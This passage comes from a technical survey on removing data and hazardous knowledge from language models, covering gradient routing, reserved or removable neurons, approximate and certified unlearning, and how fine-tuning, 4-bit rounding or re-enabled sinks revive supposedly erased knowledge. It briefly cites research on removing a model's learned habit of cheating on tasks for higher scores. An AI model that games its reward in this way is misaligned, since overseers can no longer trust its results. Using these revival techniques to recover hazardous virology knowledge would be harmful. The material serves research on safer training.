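The publisher's archive is much too small to train its own expert. It has 40 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 50 billion that each *FlexOlmo* expert trained on. An adapter or a store would suit it better, and a store would also let the developer remove one article at a time.

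Modules help much less with the 1,000 people who ask for erasure each year. The developer could put pages about private individuals in a store, but it would have to identify every such page before training the base, because it can't move a page out of the base afterwards. A virology expert module would work well for vetted users, but the frozen base will keep whatever it learns from papers that the developer's filter misses.

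## Reserving removable neurons inside a jointly trained model

A developer can train the shared weights and the removable ones together in a single run instead of freezing the base, using labels on the text to decide which weights it updates. This localises the data's influence but doesn't remove it exactly. When labels are missing, it works much better than filters and frozen bases do.

### Steering what each neuron learns

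Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, multiplies the gradients from each piece of text by a mask. Parts of the network where the mask is 1 learn from the text as usual, and parts where it is 0 don't learn from it. The model still uses all its neurons to make a prediction, so a shared neuron can help to predict a sentence about viruses without learning from it.

To make knowledge removable, the developer adds extra neurons to some layers. During training, the extra neurons learn from unwanted words at the normal rate, while the original neurons in those layers learn from unwanted words at a reduced rate. The reduced rate can be negative, which pushes the original neurons away from the right prediction. After training, the developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on wanted text to repair the damage.

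The labels don't have to cover everything. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues reserved one of the numbers that the layers of a 303-million-parameter model pass to each other. While the model learned to predict the word "California", only that number could carry the gradient. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had restricted the gradient only for "California".

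They call this effect absorption. The labelled examples first create useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons then help predict similar unlabelled text, which leaves less error for the other neurons to learn from. If this explanation is right, a developer who labels only some of the virology papers will also confine much of what the model learns from the rest to the reserved neurons.

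Cloud and colleagues tested absorption with a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. When they labelled only some of those stories, deleting the reserved neurons removed more of the model's knowledge of the topic than filtering out the labelled stories did. When they labelled all of them, the model trained on filtered data was the most resistant to relearning. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

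Their largest test was less successful. They routed 20 words, such as "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers but by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it damaged the whole model. The researchers then repaired the model on ordinary text and trained it on two hazardous papers. Its loss remained 0.18 above the original on hazardous papers but only 0.03 above on web text. The neurons had evidently stored some knowledge specific to virology, but far from all of it.

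Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, offer an explanation for this kind of damage. They trained a model in which repeated stories could update only the reserved neurons, and all other stories only the shared ones. The shared neurons therefore learned nothing from the repeated stories. They also came to rely on the reserved neurons, since both were on during training. Deleting the reserved neurons then made the model worse at new stories, and the damage grew as training went on. One remedy is to switch the reserved neurons off for part of the training, so that the shared neurons learn to work without them.

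### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues use this remedy in selective gradient masking, or SGTM, the method behind the earlier English and Spanish experiment. In that model, they reserved 64 of the 2,048 neurons in every layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which gather information from earlier words. Each text's label determines how the model trains on it.

| Label | Reserved weights during prediction | Weights that learn |
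|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | On | Reserved only |
| Wanted | Off | Shared only |
| Uncertain | On | All |

SGTM also blocks learning at a different point than Cloud and colleagues' method. Their method blocks the signal that flows back through the neurons. This also changes the gradients in earlier layers and still lets unwanted text update some of the weights that carry a layer's output. SGTM computes all the gradients normally, then discards those for the shared weights.

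In the bilingual test, Shilov and colleagues varied the share of Spanish text that was unlabelled. SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at every share above zero. The leak mentioned earlier stayed at 2% or less with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, though smaller models leaked more. But SGTM needed more training than filtering to reach the same level of English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a filtered model 80% of the way through training.

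The second test used a more realistic dataset, English Wikipedia. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on it and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. An automatic classifier had given each article a single topic, so articles on medicine or chemistry could still contain plenty of biology. The researchers compared SGTM with one filter that dropped only biology articles and another that also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows what fraction of an ordinary model's training compute would match each method's performance.

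| Method | Biology | Related subjects | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM, after deletion | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models score above 100% on other subjects because they used the computation saved by filtering to train on more of that text. SGTM removed the most biology and kept more of the related subjects than the broad filter did. Compared with the narrow filter, it reduced biology from about 5% to 1%, but it also reduced medicine and neighbouring subjects from 93% to 62%, which is a large loss if the narrow filter already removes enough biology for the developer's needs.

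SGTM's removal was also hard to reverse. In the relearning test described earlier, the SGTM model needed as much biology text to recover as the broadly filtered model, and about seven times as much as the RMU model. But some of the removal was shallower than this suggests. The SGTM model initially regained biology faster than a narrowly filtered model that was equally good at general subjects, though the two later converged.

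A developer might also want to keep the full model for vetted users. The version in the table is a poor choice for this because, even before the deletion, it was only as good at biology as an ordinary model after 15% of its training. Letting biology text update more of the shared weights raised that figure to 70%. Deleting the reserved weights then brought it down to 12%, so the removal was less complete.

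### A module for each hazardous subject

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to serve both groups of users. This is the design described earlier, in which the developer chooses how often text on a subject updates the shared weights in addition to the subject's own module. Each module is a small network beside the main one in every layer.

During training on general text, the modules are usually off, but the training program occasionally switches on a random one. This keeps general performance steady whichever modules a user has. In a test on children's stories, when the program never switched one on for general text, the model reached 98% of normal general performance with the modules off but 87% with one on. When the program always switched one on, performance with the modules off fell to 79%, because the shared weights had come to depend on the modules.

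The next table shows results for 26-million-parameter models that Roland and colleagues trained on the same set of stories, with four removable topics, such as alien encounters. The percentages again show how far through its training an ordinary model would match each result. For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 passages from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
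|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, shared weights never learn from topic text | 90% | 88% | 69% | 78% |
| GRAM, they learn 30% of the time | 94% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| GRAM, they always learn | 97% | 104% | 89% | 97% |
| Separate filtered models | 96% | 96% | 78% | 87% |
| Filtered base with LoRA adapters | 84% | 93% | 69% | 77% |
| MaxEnt | 96% | 93% | 84% | 98% |

Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data scores 78% on the removed topics, because predicting a story about aliens mostly requires knowledge of ordinary English. GRAM comes close to filtering when training updates the shared weights 30% of the time. MaxEnt, a method for editing finished models, removes less of what the model learned about these topics, and a little fine-tuning restores almost all of what it did remove.

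The main experiment used four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code such as a company's private software. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for general text. An 800-million-parameter GRAM model came close to matching filtering, and LoRA adapters on a filtered base came about equally close. Fine-tuning again restored most of what MaxEnt had removed.

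This attack was mild, using about half a million tokens per subject. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens against their filtered models, about 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the removed knowledge, as it does with filtering.

One training run with four modules that can each be on or off gives 16 (2⁴) combinations, whereas filtering would need 16 runs. The published comparisons cover six of them: no modules, each module alone, and all four together. Virology performance was as good with all four modules on as with only the virology module, even though the model had never trained with all four on. Switching on all four LoRA adapters made performance worse on every subject.

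When the labels are complete, though, the LoRA design gives a stronger guarantee. Its base never trains on the specialised subjects, so detaching an adapter meets the previous section's condition for exact removal. The LoRA design also matched GRAM in the main experiment with the same training compute, so a developer with reliable labels has little reason to choose GRAM unless users need several modules at once. This might change with a larger amount of specialised data, because small adapters have limited capacity.

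### When half the labels are missing

GRAM has its clearest advantage when many labels are missing. Roland and colleagues tested this in models with 400 million parameters, leaving half the data unlabelled. Models trained on filtered data still made 85% of the normal progress on the excluded subjects, and the LoRA design did no better. GRAM switched on all its modules for unlabelled text and trained all the parameters. After the researchers deleted the modules, progress on the excluded subjects was only 60% of normal. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 96% against 99%.

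Shilov and colleagues found direct evidence of absorption by giving their finished bilingual model new stories without masks. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much stronger updates from Spanish stories than from English ones, which showed that the model had learned to send Spanish to them.

In both studies, the researchers chose at random which labels to remove, but a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might recognise papers about influenza but miss nearly all those about an obscure virus with its own vocabulary. The California experiment suggests that absorption can extend to related material that never had labels, but it tested only a single word in a small model. Roland and colleagues list systematic labelling errors among their open questions.

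To get good results from GRAM with half the labels missing, the researchers also had to shrink each module from 10% of the main network's width to 1.25%. They found that the way the software adds up gradients from microbatches makes a large difference. In a test at 200 million parameters, they mixed different kinds of text in each update and froze the right weights separately for every microbatch. This raised performance on the subjects the model kept from 75% to 111%, while performance on the removed subjects barely changed.

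GRAM performed about as well as filtering at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though the researchers trained the 2-billion- and 5-billion-parameter models only once each. With both methods, larger models still do better on the removed subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms.

### Neurons for every article

GRAM suits a few broad subjects. On the children's stories, it still worked with 20 modules, though removal became slightly less complete. It can't work for single documents, because each module in the 800-million-parameter model has 49.2 million parameters. Giving each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles its own module would take about 295 trillion parameters.

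*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) avoids this by letting articles share neurons in different combinations. Each layer of the paper's model, NULLs, has 500 shared neurons, called the backbone, and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. The model trains on each article using the whole backbone and 100 of the sinks. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks these 100, so the same article always gets the same sinks. There are far more possible sets of 100 than there are articles.

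The method relies on differences in how easily neurons forget, without blocking any gradients. Suppose one article gives the year a village church opened. The backbone learns a little of this whenever it trains on the article, but millions of other articles then change the same weights. The article's sinks are on for only about one in 80 of those other articles, so they retain the fact better. Once the sinks can predict the year, the remaining error is small, so the backbone learns little more about it and any trace there tends to fade. Facts that appear in many articles stay in the backbone because training keeps reinforcing them.

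In their 2025 experiments, Ghosal and colleagues used sinks to collect text that models memorise through repetition. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the sinks closed more than half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and on new ones, but a good deal of memorisation remained in the shared weights. The method still worked when up to 10% of the sequences had the wrong identifier.

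For NULLs, Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on Wikipedia for seven passes, about 32 billion tokens in all. They then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the articles and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the right answer and to plausible wrong ones. To remove an article, they used the most similar article's set of sinks in place of its own.

The model then lost most of the facts it could have learned only from the removed article. It kept facts that also appeared elsewhere and facts it could infer from other articles. On all three kinds of fact, it behaved much like a model retrained without the article. Two methods for editing finished models did much worse, because they destroyed related facts about as fast as the targeted ones. NULLs averaged 56.0% on four general tests, against 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

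The researchers used a second model to test removing a larger source. They trained it on web text, sorted by topic into 5,000 groups, and on the seven Harry Potter books as one more group. With the books' sinks on, the model continued the opening words of the first book with a jumble of characters and places from the series. With those sinks off, it wrote about an association of colleges, and its loss on the books and its answers to questions about them matched those of a model trained only on the web text. Compared with that model, specially optimised prompts recovered no more of the books, and fine-tuning on part of the books restored the rest no faster.

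### The limits of shared sinks

Withholding an article's sinks takes no computation, but the contents are still in the weights. With 6 million articles using 100 sinks each, every one of the 8,000 sinks in a layer serves

6,000,000 × 100 / 8,000 = 75,000 articles.

The removed article's sinks therefore stay in use for other articles. Anyone who has the weights and the software can also use the removed article's title to recreate its set of sinks and switch them back on. The attacks on the Harry Potter model didn't include this. A secret seed would make it harder, but the knowledge would still be in the model. Withholding the sinks therefore only suppresses whatever they hold, and is best used as a stopgap until the developer can retrain the model.

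Ghosal and colleagues mention a permanent alternative, which is to set the article's sinks to zero. All their tests withhold sinks instead, and simple arithmetic shows a problem with zeroing them. Each deletion destroys 100 of the 8,000 sinks, or one in 80, and since the sets are random, every other article loses 1/80 of its own sinks on average. After *n* deletions, the expected number left to each remaining article is

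100 × (79/80)ⁿ.

| Articles deleted | Sinks left, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 |
| 10 | 88 |
| 55 | 50 |
| 100 | 28 |
| 300 | 2 |

Fifty-five deletions would leave every article with half its sinks. Nobody has measured the effect on the model, but it would probably be serious. In a smaller experiment, models trained with only 50 sinks per article gave right and wrong answers about the same probability on average. The developer could repair some of the damage by training further on the retain set, but the method's main attraction is avoiding such training.

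The 1,000 erasure requests a year came in batches of about 300 pages, so the first batch would leave the other articles with about two sinks each. To limit the loss of sinks to 10% over a year of 5,000 pages, each layer would need about 4.7 million sinks, nearly 600 times as many as in the experiment. Treating a whole archive as one source works better, because the rest of the data loses only 1/80 of its sinks when the archive is deleted. But then nobody can remove an individual article from the archive.

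The developer also has to define sources to match the removal requests. If several websites repost an article and the developer treats each copy as a separate source, the backbone is trained on the text repeatedly and is likely to learn it. Copies therefore need to share one set of sinks, just as they need to share a shard.

NULLs also has to select which source's sinks to use when it answers a question. It embeds the question and picks the source whose text has the most similar embedding. A question that draws on two articles gets the sinks of only one, a problem Ghosal and colleagues leave to future work. The developer would also have to delete the removed article's embedding, which is computed from the article's text.

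### Why deletion leaves traces

NULLs can't guarantee removal even if the developer zeroes the sinks, because every article also updates the backbone and the attention layers. The researchers found signs of this when they shrank the sink pool, so that more articles shared each sink. With an article's sinks off, the model then showed slightly more knowledge of the article than a retrained model did.

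SGTM stops text labelled as unwanted from updating the shared weights directly, but that text can still affect them indirectly. Suppose the toy model has trained on the 4, so w is at 2. The developer has labelled the 8 as unwanted, so only the removable weight v learns from it, as in the earlier example with a frozen base, and v ends at 3. The 2 comes next with the label "uncertain", so both weights are on and the prediction starts at 5. Moving it halfway to 2 lowers it by 1.5, and if w and v share the change equally, w falls to 1.25. Deleting v therefore leaves the model at 1.25, but it would have ended at 2 without the 8.

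In the bilingual experiment, Spanish text also directly updated some of the shared weights. Spanish uses many tokens that English doesn't, so Shilov and colleagues let both languages update the table that stores the numbers representing each token.

GRAM has the same two routes because its shared weights sometimes learn from virology text, and sometimes from general text while the virology module is on. A developer could close both by training the shared weights only on general text with every module off. The shared weights would then depend only on general text, so deleting a module would be exact removal if the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues varied the two settings separately and didn't report on this combination. Their results suggest that it would make the model worse at general text whenever a module was on. It would also rule out training on unlabelled text with every module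 on, which is GRAM's main advantage.

All three methods, as the researchers used them, therefore achieve localisation. That could be enough for the virology request, since GRAM and SGTM have come close to the testers' standard in small models. The publisher's archive has 40 million tokens, as many as each of GRAM's specialised subjects, so it would also fit in a module. But the publisher wants its articles' influence removed from the weights, and the developer could show only that little of it remained. A separate adapter or a searchable store would be safer for the archive.

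### From pretraining to a finished product

Most of the evidence for SGTM and GRAM comes from measurements of loss. A model that is worse at predicting virology papers probably knows less virology, but its higher loss doesn't show whether it could still help someone with a dangerous experiment. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to get meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP.

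Nobody has shown that the separation survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. If the developer fine-tunes the model with every module on, the shared weights may come to depend on the modules again. If the developer fine-tunes it with the modules off, the shared weights may change so that the modules no longer work with them. Both Roland et al. and Ghosal et al. leave this question open.

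In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from later training. They added removable neurons to frozen base models, using reinforcement learning on models of up to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuning one of 32 billion on examples. But they aimed to remove a behaviour, cheating on tasks to get a higher score, rather than the influence of particular data.

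Roland and colleagues expect that putting GRAM into production would take significant effort and that developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity. In July 2026, they called the research preliminary and said that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not applied it to its production models.

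## Editing the finished model: approximate unlearning

Every design so far depends on choices the developer makes before training. If the developer made no such choices, a company using the model can still edit its weights. This requires only the weights, examples of what the model should forget, and some ordinary text to preserve the rest of what it learned.

Editing also takes very little computation. Suppose a developer wants to edit the publisher's 40,000 articles out of a model that trained on 10 trillion tokens. Five passes over the articles' 40 million tokens, with an equal amount of ordinary text, total 400 million tokens, or 0.004% of the original training tokens. If pretraining cost $10 million, the edit would cost about $400.

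### What the methods optimise

*Gradient ascent*, the simplest method, lowers the probability p that the model gives to each text in the forget set by minimising log p, which ordinary training maximises. Because log p has no lower limit, the method has no natural stopping point. In the toy model, one step away from the 8 moved w from 3.5 to 1.25, already past 2, where a model that never trained on the 8 ends. Two more steps would take w to −2.1 and then −7.2.

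The same thing happens in real models. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels. The model was supposed to keep its knowledge of fan-written pages about the series, but its score on questions about them fell from 66.9 to 0. Developers therefore usually combine gradient ascent with a term that rewards good predictions on the retain set. This combination is often called gradient difference.

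*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) slows the ascent as it takes effect. If p₀ is the probability that the original model gave the text, and r = p/p₀, NPO minimises

(2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where β is a positive constant. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, this factor starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The model therefore almost stops changing once it has become bad at predicting the text. According to Lizzo and Heck, this significantly slows the collapse that gradient ascent causes. It doesn't always prevent it, since NPO without a retain term also scored 0 on the fan pages.

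*Representation misdirection* (RMU) works on the numbers inside the model instead of its predictions. For each token of forget-set text, it pushes the internal representation h at a chosen layer towards c·u, where u is a random direction and c sets how far to go, by minimising

‖h − c·u‖².

Another term keeps the representations of ordinary text close to their original values. The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the text is about the unwanted subject.

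*Entropy maximisation* (MaxEnt) trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about forget-set text while predicting ordinary text normally. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, complete uncertainty means giving each possible next token a probability of 0.001%.

### Edits that come with a proof

None of these methods guarantees anything about what remains in the weights. Certified unlearning gives such a guarantee, stated with the two tolerances ε and δ from the first section. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the edited model must be hard to tell apart from the output of some procedure that never sees the forget set. That procedure could be the same edit, applied to a model trained without the forget set.

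Early proofs assumed a convex loss, which has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. With such a loss, the developer can estimate how far the best weights would move without the forget set, move them there, and add a little noise to hide the error. A neural network's loss has many valleys. Later proofs allow for this but require the loss to be smooth, and most also require a measure of how smooth it is, which is hard to calculate for anything but simple models. One even assumes a single best set of weights. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, counted 98 papers on approximate methods without a certificate, 14 on certified methods for convex problems and only 11 on certified methods for non-convex ones.

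Koloskova and colleagues get rid of these assumptions by adding more noise. They first shrink the weights, if necessary, so that the length of the whole list (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most C₀. They then fine-tune on the retain set for T steps with learning rate γ, cap the length of each gradient at C₁, and add random noise to every weight at every step. The variance of that noise has to be

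σ² = 9 log(1/δ) (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T).

The noise accumulates over the T steps, although with a suitable learning rate the noise per step shrinks as T grows. With ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 100,000, the total noise on each weight has a standard deviation of about 10 × (C₀ + C₁γT). The sum in brackets is the greatest length that the whole weight vector could reach without noise, so the noise typically changes a single weight by several times that length. The developer can then train the model normally without weakening the guarantee, but so little of the old model is left that this is close to retraining from scratch.

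Koloskova and colleagues use a tighter bound in practice, and their method outperformed earlier ones in their experiments. The method is an advance for neural networks in general, but a useful certificate for a language model with billions of weights still seems a long way off.

### Hidden or erased

Without a proof, researchers have to test whether an edit erased the knowledge or only hid it. They can fine-tune the edited model on some of the facts the edit targeted, then test it on the others. If the facts are unrelated, learning some of them shouldn't help with the rest unless the rest are still in the weights. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) summarises tests of this kind on several methods, none of which came close to halving the model's accuracy on the held-out facts.

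Newer results vary more by method. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) edited a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget facts about celebrities, cutting its accuracy on those facts from 92% to 0%. After they fine-tuned the edited models on a tenth of the facts, accuracy on the rest returned to 68% for gradient ascent, 53% for RMU and 18% for NPO. Some of these answers may be guesses, since nobody can retrain Llama without the celebrities for comparison, but guessing is unlikely to explain 68%. Even fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the facts restored accuracy to 14–19% for these three methods. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that harmless text tends to revive what an edited model has supposedly forgotten.

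To find the reason, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of a forgotten answer. Erasing the answer should weaken the neurons that raise its probability, but the edits mostly strengthened neurons that lower it. Suppose the neurons in favour of an answer contribute 10, and the edit leaves them alone but strengthens others until they contribute −12. The model stops giving the answer, but later training that disturbs the strengthened neurons can bring it back.

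Knowledge can return without any training. Companies often quantise a model, rounding its weights to fewer bits, to make it cheaper to run. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested edits that included some protection for the retain set. On average, the edited models kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

Rounding weights to 4 bits can erase small edits. If the largest weight in a group is 200, 4-bit rounding uses steps of 25 and 8-bit rounding uses steps of about 1.6. An edit that lowers a weight from 30 to 28 disappears at 4 bits, because both values round to 25, but it survives at 8 bits. Edits tend to be this small because developers use very low learning rates to protect the model's other abilities.

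Rounding an edited model's weights to 4 bits can restore text that the edit seemed to have removed, but a retrained model doesn't have this problem. On a 100-point measure of how closely a model reproduces the Harry Potter novels, the unedited model scored 99.8, a retrained one 14.3, and one edited with a form of gradient ascent 13.0. After 4-bit rounding, the retrained model scored 13.6 and the edited one 75.6.

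Larger edits survive rounding better. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate and changed only the parts of the model most relevant to the novels, a model edited with NPO reproduced none of the novels' text, even after rounding to 4 bits. The same change to gradient ascent cut a truthfulness score from 35.1 to 0.2, so it isn't a safe default. *KUDA* (2026), which alters the model's internal representations, seems to do better. Its forgetting largely survived rounding to both 8 and 4 bits, though the model lost some general ability at 4 bits.

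*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a test that uses simple classifiers to recognise forget-set text from the edited models' internal representations, without changing the models. The test detected traces of this text for all the major unlearning methods on two standard benchmarks.

Perhaps the most telling experiment comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues' *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its predictions in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model, a perfect target that real edits never have. No test of the model's outputs would have revealed a problem. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, so changing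 a model's predictions evidently isn't enough to change what its weights contain.

### More durable edits

Some recent edits last much longer. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the fact that a model's internal representations vary a lot in a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly in all the others. Ordinary edits mostly move representations along the shared directions. Fine-tuning on related text pushes along the same directions, so it often reverses more than 90% of the change there. In their simplified theory, the share that fine-tuning reverses in T steps is about

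1 − e^(−cσ²T),

where σ is the spread along the direction and c is a constant. By the time one direction has recovered 90%, a direction with a tenth of the spread has recovered only 2.3%.

Their method, MCU, removes the shared directions before it calculates the loss, so that the edit acts on the other directions. It works best when combined with two earlier techniques: MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of the feed-forward layers away from their original direction, and CIR, which removes the shared directions from the gradients. The next table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on hazardous biology questions, where guessing scores 25%. The researchers fine-tuned each edited model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%.

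| Method | Hazard test after editing | Hazard test after fine-tuning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The last row is a very good result for editing, because fine-tuning brought the model back only to about the level of guessing and the model lost almost no general knowledge in the edit. CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU adds a little more. On computer security, the score for the same combination rose from 25.9% to 31.6%. However, Xiao and colleagues didn't test rounding or prompts designed to get around the edit. Their fine-tuning also used far less material than O'Brien and colleagues used against filtered models, so the two results aren't comparable.

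Other new methods make smaller gains. Yang and colleagues propose a method that stops an edit from strengthening the neurons that lower an answer's probability. On their test, it let accuracy return to 15%, only slightly better than NPO's 18%, but on a Qwen model the figures were 5% and 23%. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a stage after RMU. This stage reduced the return of knowledge after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, but it also slightly reduced what the model kept. A good score before fine-tuning is weak evidence of durability. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 on a test about invented authors, well ahead of competing methods, but still did worse after its developers fine-tuned the model on the forget set.

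*Distillation* abandons most of the old weights. In the Korean experiment, Lee and colleagues also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model's predictions. The new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They then used edited bilingual models as teachers. The students kept the edited behaviour and relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

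Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting it from a damaged copy of the edited model:

(1 − α) × edited weights + αβ × random noise.

With α at 0 the student keeps all the old weights, and with α at 1 it keeps none. Higher values made the removal more durable but lengthened the repair. At its strongest, this method, called UNDO, matched the durability of perfect filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It worked less well for removing hazardous knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The removal became more durable, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88%, perhaps because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

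For a $10 million model, UNDO at full strength would cost $6–8 million, while replaying the last 5% of pretraining would cost $500,000 if the developer had planned for it. But many developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. For almost no extra cost, they could edit the large model before distilling it, which makes this one of the more practical ideas in the field. The removal still isn't exact, because the smaller model learns from one that trained on the forget set.

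### Damage to neighbouring knowledge

In Xiao and colleagues' biology test, RMU lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 20 points. The damage is usually concentrated close to the target, and an average like this can hide that. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) describes image generators that drew worse donkeys and zebras after an edit removed horses. The more a concept overlapped with others in the model, the more damage an edit did.

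An edit can remove too little as well as too much. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), language models that had unlearned one example could still answer questions about similar ones. As with exact removal, the developer has to find the copies of the data before removing it.

### Training a model that is easier to edit

A developer can reduce this damage in advance without building a removable part. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, fine-tuned models on invented biographies and family relationships, varying only how the text presented the facts. A fact was much harder to remove when it shared a passage with facts the model had to keep. Removal was easier when the forget set consisted of whole passages, or when each fact at least had its own sentence. A company that fine-tunes a model on staff profiles could therefore put home addresses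 and job histories in separate texts.

Facts that the training data stated in three different ways were harder to remove than facts it stated once. Rewording only the facts to be kept made removal easier. Rewording all the facts helped overall, but each rewording adds another derived text to trace. Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, so nobody knows whether these results hold for pretraining.

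How a model organises its knowledge also affects how well editing works. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) reported that editing works less well when a model represents the forget set and the retain set in similar ways, or "entangles" them. That study varied the data, so something else about the data could have caused the difference. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data and the editing methods the same and varied the model. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, using SGTM, the method with reserved neurons, for between none and all of the training. The more they used it, the more the models separated biology from other subjects. They then left the reserved neurons in place and edited every model with three methods.

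The comparison used edits that raised each model's loss on biology by the same amount. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the damage to other subjects was only about a quarter as large in the most separated models as in the ordinary model. With the third method, which fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting point, the damage was only 1.3 times lower in the most separated models, and the margins of error overlapped.

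This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, though Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed other things about the models too. RMU also did very little damage to any of the six models, so cutting that damage to a quarter made little absolute difference. A developer who had trained with SGTM would normally just delete the reserved neurons. Editing might then help remove what the deletion leaves behind, but the study didn't test that.

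### What an edit can satisfy

Editing works best for demands about what a hosted model produces. If a rightsholder wants a chatbot to stop reciting a text, the developer can edit the model for a few hundred dollars, test the exact version it serves, including any rounding of the weights, and add an output filter for whatever the edit misses. Users with only API access can't round the weights themselves. But some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and would have to repeat the tests on each customer's version or keep the filter running.

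The 1,000 erasure requests a year are harder to handle. Edits take little enough compute to run 17 times a year, within the one-month deadline, and they could make people's details harder to extract until the next full retraining. But people routinely round and fine-tune public weights, so to pass the EDPB's test the developer would have to show that neither brings the details back. It would also have to check that the damage from 17 edits doesn't accumulate.

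For the virology case, distillation has come close to meeting the testers' standard for relearning, but only in small models and on harmless subjects. Xiao and colleagues' method is promising, but they didn't compare it with a model trained on filtered data. Either method would be a reasonable extra layer of protection for a hosted model. For public weights, filtering before training has much stronger evidence.

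No ordinary edit can satisfy the publisher, because nobody can tell how much the articles still influence the edited weights. An edit might not satisfy even an order like the one in Munich, which concerns only memorised text, if the lyrics come back when someone rounds the weights to 4 bits.

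## Checking that the data is gone

A publisher may receive a letter confirming the removal of its articles, but nobody can prove the removal from the new weights alone. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that the same weights can arise with or without a given example.

### Why the claim has to concern the procedure

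Suppose the toy model starts at w = 2 and trains on a batch of 8 and 2, moving halfway towards their average. The average is 5, so w ends at 3.5. A batch of 4 and 6 has the same average and would also take w to 3.5. A developer who has promised to remove the 8 could therefore leave the model unchanged and write "4 and 6" in the training log. Anyone who repeated the step from the log would still get 3.5.

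Thudi and colleagues call this forging. In a real network the match is only approximate, but it improves with the size of the batch, because averages over many examples differ less from one another. Let σ² be the variance of the update from a single example, added up over all the weights. For a batch of b examples, the chance that the average update lies further than ε from its expected value is at most

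σ²/(bε²).

Quadrupling the batch size cuts this limit to a quarter. Thudi and colleagues tried forging on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With 1,000 images in a batch, the forged step produced weights within about 0.000001 of the logged ones. They concluded that a developer can make checkable claims only about its procedure, and that outsiders must be able to audit that procedure.

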